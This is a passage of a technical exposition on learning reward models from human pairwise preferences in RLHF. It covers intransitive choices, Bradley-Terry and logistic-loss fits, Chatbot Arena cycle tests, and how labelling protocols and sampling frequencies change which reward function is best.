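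### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Even a single labeller with a fixed view of each response's value may produce choices that fail the cycle test. Xing models a labeller who has limited attention to spend on a comparison. The log-odds of choosing y over y' are

ℓ = η + β(R(y) − R(y')),

where R is the value the labeller would assign after careful thought, β measures how well the labeller detects the difference, and η is a bias towards one response that has nothing to do with its value. An even split can then mean that the responses are equally good, or that one is much better but the labeller can't easily see why.

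If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the choices pass the cycle test, because β only rescales the values. If β varies, they generally fail. In Xing's example, A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds are small for A over B and A over C but five times larger for B over C. With log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, the probabilities are 60%, 60% and 88%. The majority prefers the higher-valued response in every pair, but a score that matched the probabilities for A over B and B over C exactly would require 92% for A over C instead of 60%. This could happen if B and C were the same text except for one wrong number, which is easy to notice when they are side by side, while A was organised differently. A reward model fitted to these choices is a compromise that ranks B above A.

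Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure considered judgement, either. If labellers consistently prefer familiar formats, the bias between two responses may be the difference between their format scores. A Bradley-Terry score then fits the choices exactly, but it combines value with format. Xing also proves that if η can take any value, any assignment of values to responses is compatible with any set of preference probabilities. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate value, attention and bias.

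As evidence that β varies, Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time. One unit of difference changed the log-odds by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the participant. In a preference dataset where different people label different pairs, this variation between people would make β vary between pairs.

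Participants also took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that labelling platforms record response times to help distinguish real ties from hidden differences. This is untested for text, where a labeller may decide quickly after overlooking a subtle factual error. The bar experiment had no comparable case.

### Labellers who judge by regret

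In robotics and games, people often compare trajectory segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, instead of written responses. Developers usually assume that a segment's score is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

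regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward that an agent can still obtain from a given state. For example, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape incurs a penalty. The second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

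To compare the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted held-out choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. Their logistic losses were 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. On a single comparison, a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of 57%, and 0.62 corresponds to 54%.

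In Knox and colleagues' model, preferences based on regret still pass the cycle test. The model keeps the logistic formula, so a segment's regret with the sign reversed is an exact Bradley-Terry score. The mistake is treating that score as a sum of ordinary rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the function fitted to individual steps then approximates the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but errors in a learned version can change them.

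People may also judge an agent by what they expect it to do next. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but a bad one for a poor driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple priming could change those beliefs. If labellers hold different beliefs, their pooled choices can fail the cycle test even when each labeller's choices pass.

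### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for such failures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two language models. The dataset contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and then took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent cycles to check.

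Xing estimated the log-odds for each pair and found the scores whose differences came closest to those log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic share is the fraction of the weighted sum of squared log-odds that these scores don't explain. It would be zero if an exact score existed and the number of votes were unlimited. With limited votes, chance produces some cyclic share, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The real share was 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.007.

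The preferences depart from an exact score by a small but statistically clear amount. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, close to the 0.0038 that Xing's theory predicts from the cyclic part. For evenly matched models, misjudging each win probability by about 3 percentage points would produce the same loss. Part of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits, or about 2 points. No single triangle of models stands out, so the evidence comes from the total over all cycles. The test does not determine whether one ordering of the 32 models could match every majority.

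The result holds when Xing requires 200 votes per pair, and more weakly with 50 (p = 0.046). Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06 on the original pairs, and the effect is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are also included. Xing attributes this to the large number of uninformative votes, which pull all the log-odds towards zero. Still, whether Xing can reject an exact score depends partly on how the analysis treats voters who had no preference.

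The result is also hard to apply to reward models, because the votes compare language models rather than individual responses, and they combine many people and prompts. Suppose coding, translation and poetry prompts are equally common, and every voter ranks the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on translation and C, A, B on poetry. The pooled votes form a cycle, but a reward model sees the prompt and can use a different order for each type. Pooling can also hide cycles, since opposite cycles on two kinds of prompt cancel out. Xing notes that the votes are consistent with varying attention but don't show that it is the cause, and that the platform chose which pairs to compare.

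A direct test would need many judgements of the same responses. In the opening example, where three responses have preference probabilities of 70% each, labellers would have to judge each of the three pairs about 80 times before the cycle sum of 0.85 was twice its standard error. Testing just these three responses to one prompt would therefore take about 240 judgements.

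## Whether a best reward function in the class is well defined

The agnostic standard compares a learned reward model with the best in its class, even when preferences form cycles. "The best" can mean either the best-in-class risk, which is a number, or a particular reward function that achieves it. The number always exists, but the function may not exist or may not be unique, and it can change when the developer asks the same people about different pairs.

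### The lowest risk and the function that reaches it

Once the comparison distribution, the preference probabilities, the loss and the class are fixed, each function in H has an expected loss, which can't be negative. Any non-empty set of non-negative numbers has a greatest lower bound, so the best-in-class risk exists. This argument requires no assumption about how people choose.

For the ranking error, some function in the class also reaches this bound whenever labellers compare finitely many pairs. A function's error depends only on which response it scores higher in each pair, or whether it ties them. Only finitely many such patterns are possible, so one of them has the lowest error.

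The logistic loss may have no best reward function even with two responses. If every labeller prefers A to B and A's score exceeds B's by d, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is about 0.007 for d = 5 and 0.00005 for d = 10. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite scores minimize it. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) shows more generally that if some choice of weights classifies every observation correctly, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but no weights make it exactly zero.

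Developers sometimes build such data on purpose. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses to a prompt and pair the best, as the chosen response, with the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, assume that a hidden reward function decides which response is best. The same response then wins a given pair every time, and if the class is unbounded, the gap in reward between the two responses can grow without limit.

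*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates a theorem that Ford proved in 1957 for a fixed set of responses with freely adjustable scores. The theorem uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. Finite best scores exist, and are unique up to an added constant, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

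If chains of wins don't lead from every response to every other, some group of responses has never lost to a response outside it. Raising the whole group's scores by the same amount never increases the loss, and it decreases the loss if the group has beaten any outsider. If chains of wins do connect every response to every other, widely spread scores give too high a loss to be best. Suppose the highest of n scores exceeds the lowest by G. A chain of at most n − 1 wins leads from the lowest-scoring response to the highest, so in at least one of those wins the loser outscores the winner by G/(n − 1) or more. The loss on that comparison alone is greater than G/(n − 1). *ChoiceRank* (2016) uses this idea in its proof for a related model.

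*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a best function may not exist even when the comparisons link all the responses. A developer can check Ford's condition only after seeing which responses won. The condition always fails for a dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair, since each pair has an arrow in only one direction. A class that can score every response freely therefore has no best function on such a sample. It may still have one for the underlying preference probabilities, because if labellers are never unanimous, enough labels would produce arrows in both directions.

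A developer can restore a best function by capping the scores or by adding a penalty for large ones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a unique solution. But when every labeller prefers A to B, the penalty determines how far A's score exceeds B's. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 2.1 and A has an 89% chance of being chosen, while with λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.9 and the chance is 98%.

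The agnostic guarantee holds even without a best function because it refers only to the infimum of the loss. A learner that gives A a lead of 3 has a logistic loss within 0.05 of the infimum, and so does one that gives A a lead of 300.

### Ties between reward functions

When a best function exists, there are usually many. The ranking error depends only on the order of the responses, so any scores that preserve the order are equally good. Under the logistic loss, the differences between scores matter, but labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore add a separate constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. If a coding answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, that is no evidence that the coding answer is better. Requiring the scores to average zero for each prompt removes all of these constants, while requiring it only over the whole dataset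 removes just one overall constant.

Comparison data may not determine relative scores even for responses to the same prompt. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these pairs, the data don't show how much higher or lower A should score than C. Pukdee and colleagues define preference probabilities only for pairs that labellers compare.

A restricted class can settle such gaps without any human judgement. Suppose the reward is a single weight times the number of words, and labellers only compare 100-word responses with 200-word ones. Their choices determine the weight, which also determines the preference between 300 words and 1,000. If the class also allows a term for squared length, many pairs of weights fit the choices equally well, and some favour 300 words while others favour 1,000. The best function is unique in the smaller class, but its ranking of the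 longer responses comes from the developer's choice of formula.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose labellers choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and compare the three pairs equally often. The irreducible error is 30%. The order A, B, C contradicts one majority, so its ranking error is (30% + 30% + 70%)/3, or 43.3%. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B have the same error. The three reverse orders each match only one majority and have an error of 56.7%. Any scores with a tie have an error of 50%. The best-in-class risk is therefore 43.3%, but three orders reach it, and each puts a different response first.

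The logistic loss has a single best solution, and it is none of these orders. Let a, b and c be the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A. They sum to zero because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The expected loss on the first pair is

0.7 ln(1 + e^(−a)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^a) = ln(1 + e^(−a)) + 0.3a,

and the other two pairs have the same form. When we add the three losses, the terms 0.3a, 0.3b and 0.3c cancel. What remains is the average of ln(1 + e^(−a)), ln(1 + e^(−b)) and ln(1 + e^(−c)). This function curves upwards, so its average is lowest when the three leads are equal, and they can only be equal at zero.

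The best reward function under the logistic loss therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The result would be the same if the 70% were 51% or 99%. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) uses rock-paper-scissors as the extreme case. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively and meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model correctly gives them equal skill but predicts a 50% chance of winning in games whose result is certain.

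Here too, a small excess risk doesn't determine how A, B and C are ordered. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C have a ranking error of 43.3%, while scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have an error of 56.7%. Both sets have exactly the same logistic loss, only 0.0025 above the minimum in the class, so a learner that comes within that margin could return either.

### The same people, different questions

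The three orders tie only because the pairs are equally common. Each order contradicts one majority, which adds less error when labellers compare that pair less often. Suppose half of the comparisons are between A and B, 30% between B and C, and 20% between C and A. The order A, B, C contradicts the majority only on C and A, so its error is 30% plus 40% of 20%, or 38%. If instead 20% of the comparisons are between A and B and half are between C and A, the best order is B, C, A.

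| Share of comparisons (AB, BC, CA) | Error of A, B, C | Error of B, C, A | Error of C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 50% | 38% | 42% |

The people and their preference probabilities are the same in every row. The logistic loss produces the same two reversals. With the frequencies in the second row, A's best score is 0.34 above B's and 0.37 above C's. This implies that labellers prefer A to C 59% of the time, although 70% of them choose C. Spearing and colleagues call the result of such unequal pairings an "illusory ranking".

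Comparing all pairs equally often doesn't give a neutral answer, because someone still has to decide which responses to include. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of B to the cycle, and labellers split evenly between the two versions. A now beats two of its three rivals, and C loses to two. If all six pairs are compared equally often, the order A, B, C becomes the only best one, apart from the order of the two copies, with an error of 40% against 46.7% for the others. Under the logistic loss, A's reward is 0.2 higher than that of either copy. A has moved to the top because the developer added a response that loses to it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard penalised fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others, which makes the fit more robust but requires the developer to choose a measure of resemblance.

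*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that when each observation is only a win or a loss, even a carefully chosen set of pairs no longer guarantees that the fitted scores separate the consistent part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

How often labellers see each pair can matter even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If the class contains an order that matches every majority, that order minimises the ranking error whatever the frequencies, but the order that minimises the logistic loss can still depend on them. Suppose B beats A 51% of the time, A beats C 95% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, so the majority order is B, A, C. If the developer draws both responses in a pair independently, with A and B equally common, the scores that minimise the logistic loss rank the responses by average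 win rate. When C makes up 2% of the responses, B ranks first with an average of 50.6% to A's 50.4%. When C makes up 4%, A ranks first with 51.3% to B's 50.7%.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which the same change, from 2% to 4%, flips the response preferred by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The flip would remain with infinite data and every pair covered. The paper also uses average win rate to rank the answers to a survey question about buying an electric car, and moving a fifth of the sampling weight between answers changes which one comes first.

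In a restricted class, the best fit can depend on how often each pair of responses is compared, even when the choices follow a true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests DPO on three responses, using a policy with one adjustable parameter. DPO ranked the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward when some pairs were compared more often than others, but it raised the average reward when each pair was compared ten times.

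### What the labelling protocol fixes

A developer could specify the frequencies, for instance by sampling pairs in proportion to how often users would see them. The preference probabilities would still depend on who the labellers are, what instructions they have, how the responses are displayed and how much time they have.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the procedure matters when the underlying reward is held fixed. Participants learned the rules and scoring of a delivery game on a grid, then compared short stretches of play. The researchers tried to get them to judge either by the summed reward or by regret, the shortfall from the best possible play.

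In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's summed reward on screen, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but choices in the first two groups moved significantly towards the quantity they saw. In another experiment, ten people learned to calculate summed reward and ten learned to calculate regret. Both groups' choices moved in the intended direction compared with those of ten untrained people. When the researchers repeated the training and then moved people to a different game, only the training in summed reward had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that the people trained in regret were tired from calculating it and learning a new game. Their choices were also closer to regret from the start.

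Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Three groups of nine people answered different questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards the summed reward, but the one about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices in the intended direction, but one significantly moved them towards regret.

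These groups were small, and people comparing written responses have no official scoring system. Still, the experiments show that people who have learned the same rewards can make different choices when the developer changes the screen or the training. Each version of the procedure has its own preference probabilities and so may have its own best reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because choices that fit the assumed formula better often let the algorithm learn a better reward. The approximation error can then fall because the labellers choose differently, even though the class is the same.

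Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels on text don't record a preference at all. Survey research has long found that people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that rewording a question or reordering the options affects their answers. Labellers may also understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In data from two preference datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators changes the labeller pool as well as reducing noise, so the reversals don't show which judgement was genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

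Choices can also vary within one protocol. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that each pair has one stable preference probability and suggests that the probability may shift with the labeller's state. If the mix of labellers, sessions and working conditions stays the same, the preference probability is an average over that mix, and the best-in-class risk still exists as a benchmark. This variation becomes a problem when the mix differs between training and testing.

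### When choices respond to the model

The assumption of a fixed distribution fails more seriously if the model affects the choices. In the study by Dandekar and colleagues, participants compared pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Some first watched a video of the car driving safely, while others saw it drift across lanes and crash. In responses given with extreme confidence, participants who had seen the crash favoured the cautious car more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. If watching the current model affects labellers in this way, each new version could change their choices.

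Learning theory has two replacements for the fixed benchmark. Agnostic online learning does without a distribution. In each round the learner picks a reward function, then sees a comparison and the labeller's choice, and incurs a loss. After T rounds its regret is

(total loss of the functions it used) − (lowest total loss of any single function in H on the same rounds).

This regret measures the learner's performance and is unrelated to the regret of a stretch of play. One standard algorithm starts with equal weights on every function in a finite class. Each round, it picks a function at random in proportion to the weights, then reduces the weight of each function that errs. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable rate of reduction, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln|H|/2). With 1,000 functions, the expected regret averages at most 5 percentage points per round after about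 1,380 rounds. The bound holds however the choices depend on earlier rounds, provided they don't depend on the current random pick.

Infinite classes are harder to learn online than from a fixed distribution. Suppose responses differ only in formality, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and each reward function favours responses close to its own ideal level. The function prefers the more formal of two responses exactly when its ideal lies above their midpoint, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. But an opponent can make any learner err half the time on average by repeatedly choosing pairs whose midpoint lies within the range of ideal levels still possible, and tossing a coin to decide each winner. Some ideal level still fits every choice. Labellers aren't opponents of this kind, but a finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee success in online learning.

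Low regret also has a limited meaning, because it is measured on the choices that people actually made. Suppose labellers pick the longer response 55% of the time when the model in use was trained to be long, and the shorter one 80% of the time when it was trained to be short. A learner that always uses "longer is better" has an error of 45%. On the same choices, "shorter is better" would have an error of 55%, so the learner has no regret. But if it had used "shorter is better" from the start, its error would have been 20%, because people would have chosen differently.

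Performative prediction accounts for this response by replacing the single distribution with D(r), the distribution of comparisons and choices that follow when the developer trains and deploys a model with reward function r. The performative risk of r is its expected loss on D(r). The infimum of this risk over the class exists for the same reason as before. In the example, "shorter is better" attains it, with a risk of 20%.

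Developers may never find this function by collecting new data and retraining. A reward function is performatively stable if it is the best one for the choices it brings about. In the example both functions are stable, so a developer who starts with "longer is better" has no reason to switch. There may be no stable function. If people grow tired of whichever style the model uses and pick the other style 60% of the time, every round of retraining reverses the previous one. Retraining settles on a single stable function if the loss curves strongly enough and people's choices respond weakly enough to the model. The logistic loss needs a regularization penalty to meet the first condition, and whether text labellers' choices meet the second is an empirical question.

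A low performative risk doesn't show that a model has adapted to people either. "Shorter is better" has the lower error because deploying it makes people's choices more uniform. The risk is 20% whether people discovered that they like short answers or became used to them.

### Relative to a protocol, or to people

On one reading, the benchmark is sound as long as the developer states the protocol, just as a published opinion poll states the wording and sample its results depend on. Once the developer has fixed the labeller pool, the prompts, the way of drawing pairs, the instructions, the interface and the time allowed, the best-in-class risk is a definite number for any given class and loss. Another team could check it by repeating the protocol. The guarantee in agnostic theory is no broader than this, since it always refers to one distribution.

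The other reading is that such a number isn't a benchmark for human preferences as such, because another reasonable protocol, with the same people, might make a different function the best. A developer who reports that a model is within 2% of the best available approximation to what people want has left this out. In the cycle, nothing in the preference probabilities favours the order A, B, C over B, C, A, so the developer decides between them, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how often to ask about each pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that how the pairs are sampled affects how far RLHF can fall short of the highest average satisfaction among users, and that in the worst case the shortfall has no limit.

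The second objection is weak where one response is plainly better. If large majorities agree under every reasonable wording, form no cycles, and fit an order within the class, the order with the lowest ranking error is the same under every protocol that compares the relevant pairs. The objection is strongest for close splits and contested values, where a small change of procedure can reverse a majority. A developer can find some of these cases by reweighting existing comparisons, refitting the model and looking for pairs whose order changes. To detect the influence of instructions or the interface, the developer has to change them and have labellers compare the same pairs again.

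## What the logistic loss recovers when no reward function is correct

Developers want a reward model with a low ranking error, but they train it on the logistic loss. If some function in the class reproduces every preference probability, that function minimises both losses, so the substitution does no harm given enough data. Otherwise, different functions may minimise the two losses, and more data won't change that.

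### Why developers use a substitute for ranking error

Suppose labellers compare some of the pairs from a list of N responses and always agree. The ordering with the lowest ranking error puts the loser ahead of the winner in the fewest compared pairs. Finding this ordering is the minimum feedback arc set problem on a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

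An agnostic learner only has to come close to the best ordering, but this can be hard too. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in 2008 that even when some ordering agrees with 99% of the arrows, finding one that agrees with more than 51% is NP-hard. The result also holds for percentages closer to 100% and 50%. A random ordering agrees with about half the arrows. Their proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven hypothesis about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

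The problem becomes easier when labellers compare every pair. Finding the best ordering is still NP-hard, but Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme in 2007. For any fixed ε above zero, it finds an ordering that contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many arrows as the best one. The scheme also covers split votes, where putting A above B adds the share of labellers who prefer B to the ordering's error.

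An ordering of a fixed list can't score new responses, so a reward model needs features. With a linear reward, each comparison becomes a feature difference labelled with the winner, and the learner looks for the halfspace that gets the most labels right. Two groups (Guruswami and Raghavendra, and Feldman and colleagues) proved in 2006 that this is also hard. For any small ε and δ, it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some halfspace classifies a fraction 1 − ε of the examples correctly from the case where none classifies more than 1/2 + δ correctly. The result carries over to comparisons because any labelled point can serve as a feature difference once it has an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight acts as the halfspace's threshold.

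So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that outputs a linear reward comes close to the best linear reward on every dataset. When the feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution, a 2005 algorithm by Kalai and colleagues comes within any fixed ε of the best halfspace's error in polynomial time. But it outputs a polynomial in the feature differences, which may not correspond to any score for individual responses.

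The logistic loss avoids these difficulties because it is convex in the scores, and in the weights of a linear reward. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, so standard methods can get as close to its lowest value as the developer likes. But the hardness results show that finding a nearly optimal linear ranking is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, minimising the logistic loss must therefore sometimes produce a linear reward that ranks much worse than the best one.

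### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove what the logistic loss finds in general. Take one pair with preference probability p, and suppose the reward model predicts q. The expected loss on this pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The entropy H(p) is the loss of a predictor that knows p. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the additional loss from predicting q instead, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over the comparison distribution D gives

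R(r) = E_D[H(p)] + E_D[KL(p ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')))].

The reward function appears only in the second term. Minimising the logistic loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model in the class that is closest to the preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often labellers see it. Pukdee and colleagues contrast this with fitting a model of the whole training record, which would also have to predict which responses the developer shows labellers.

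When the learner can set every response's score freely, the model that minimizes the logistic loss predicts the right total number of wins for each response, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum. With a linear reward, the model instead predicts the right average features of the winners. If word count is a feature, for example, the model predicts the correct average length of the chosen response, even if it predicts individual choices poorly.

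In the earlier example with three responses, labellers choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. If the pairs are equally common, the closest Bradley-Terry model predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. It is wrong by 6 points on every pair, but it matches each response's average win rate, which is 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. The fitted model would be the same if labellers really did choose 64%, 64% and 76% of the time, because it depends only on these averages, and shifting the probabilities by equal amounts around a cycle leaves them unchanged.

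Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. One set of preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model. The other did not follow any Bradley-Terry model, but the closest one to it was the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 for the first set and 0.07 for the second. The error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second. The experiment confirms where training converges, but it does not measure how large the remaining error is for human data, because the researchers chose how far the second set departed from the Bradley-Terry formula.

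Xing derives a simpler form for preferences close to an even split. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4. If the log-odds are ℓ and the model's score difference is d, the two probabilities then differ by about (ℓ − d)/4, and the KL divergence is about

(ℓ − d)²/8.

Fitting the reward model becomes a weighted least-squares problem of choosing scores whose differences are as close as possible to the log-odds. The best fit leaves the cyclic part of the preferences as a residual. When the learner can set the scores freely, this residual adds one eighth of its mean square to the logistic loss. In the example with 70% on every pair, the log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.85, and the least-squares fit leaves a third of this, 0.28, on each pair. The predicted increase in loss is 0.28²/8, or 0.010, compared with a true increase of 0.0085.

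### A fit that reverses a majority

In that example, the fitted reward gives the wrong probabilities but the right order. In Xing's example of varying attention, the order is wrong too. In this example, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive and the three pairs are equally common.

Fix C's score at zero and write a and b for the scores of A and B. In the small-signal form, the conditions for a minimum are

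2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε.

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the fit puts B first. Around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, but differences between scores must add up to zero. The least-squares fit therefore subtracts a third of the excess, 5ε/3, from each step. B's lead over C stays positive, but A leads B by only ε, so the subtraction reverses the sign. In general, when preferences are close to even, the fit reverses a majority if the cyclic part of the log-odds on that pair has the same sign as the log-odds and a larger magnitude.

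The reversal also occurs when preferences are further from even. With ε = 0.4, the exact scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Labellers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The order A, B, C would have a ranking error of 30.7%, equal to the irreducible error. The fitted order contradicts the majority on A and B, which raises the error by about 20 percentage points on a third of the comparisons, so the excess ranking error is about 6.6 points. Some scores rank every pair as the majority does, so the approximation error under the ranking loss is zero, but minimising the logistic loss exactly does not produce those scores.

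Training close enough to the minimum logistic loss guarantees this error. Any scores that tie A with B or put A ahead have a logistic loss at least 0.0009 above the minimum, so a learner that comes within 0.0008 of the minimum must wrongly rank B above A. A poorly trained model might rank the responses correctly by luck.

### Average win rates and pooled labellers

If every pair is equally common and the learner can set the scores freely, the logistic loss ranks responses by their average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total of wins is also higher, and the predicted totals equal the real ones. In the table, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 64% and C 26%. B therefore ranks above A, even though A narrowly beats both rivals, because B's large win over C makes up for its narrow loss to A.

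Ranking by average win rate amounts to a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Minimising the ranking error instead means agreeing with as many pairwise votes as possible. When every pair is equally common, a candidate who beats every rival by a majority always comes first under this second criterion, but may lose a Borda count.

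Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell connected this to data pooled from different annotators in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which criterion they apply. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit combines preferences across these contexts by Borda count.

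Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and they always choose accordingly. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. The excess ranking error is 6.7 points, almost the same as in Xing's example, even though every labeller here is consistent and attentive.

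B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of labellers rank A last, so a developer who wants to avoid responses that many users dislike might prefer the Borda order. The drawback is again that the order of A and B depends on C. Because the reward model gives each response a single score, the developer also can't tell from the score whether B is a compromise or everyone's favourite.

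Neither method necessarily maximises average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study this problem in their paper on distortion. In their setting, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, whose scores are those values multiplied by a constant β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy it learns, in the worst case over users.

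Comparisons between two responses, A and B, can favor the one that users value less on average. Suppose 30% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.1, and let β be 10. The first group almost always chooses A, and the second chooses B 73% of the time. B then wins 51% of comparisons, even though its average value is 0.07 and A's is 0.30. No method that uses only these comparisons can detect the mistake, because users who are nearly indifferent could also produce the 51% figure. If the users chose more noisily, with β = 1, A would win 55% of the time. When choices are noisy, average win rates can reflect some information about how much people care.

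As β grows, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β, even with no limit on how far training can move the policy from the starting model. So the distortion comes partly from asking people only which response they prefer, and partly from how these methods use the answers.

### Guarantees that connect the two losses

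Learning theorists have studied when a low value of one loss ensures a low value of another. The classical property is Bayes-consistency, which means that if a sequence of predictors approaches the lowest possible logistic loss, its classification error also approaches the lowest possible level. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* that this property describes only the limit and applies only when the learner may choose from all measurable functions. For comparisons, even the class of all reward functions is too restricted, because it may not contain one that matches every preference probability.

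H-consistency bounds are meant for restricted classes. They have the form

excess ranking error + G_rank ≤ Γ(excess logistic loss + G_log),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Each G is a "minimizability gap", the best-in-class risk minus the average of the lowest risks that the class could reach on each pair separately. If both gaps are zero, driving the excess logistic loss to zero also drives the excess ranking error to zero. In general the gaps aren't zero, and Mao and colleagues note that training can't reduce them, because they depend only on the class and the distribution.

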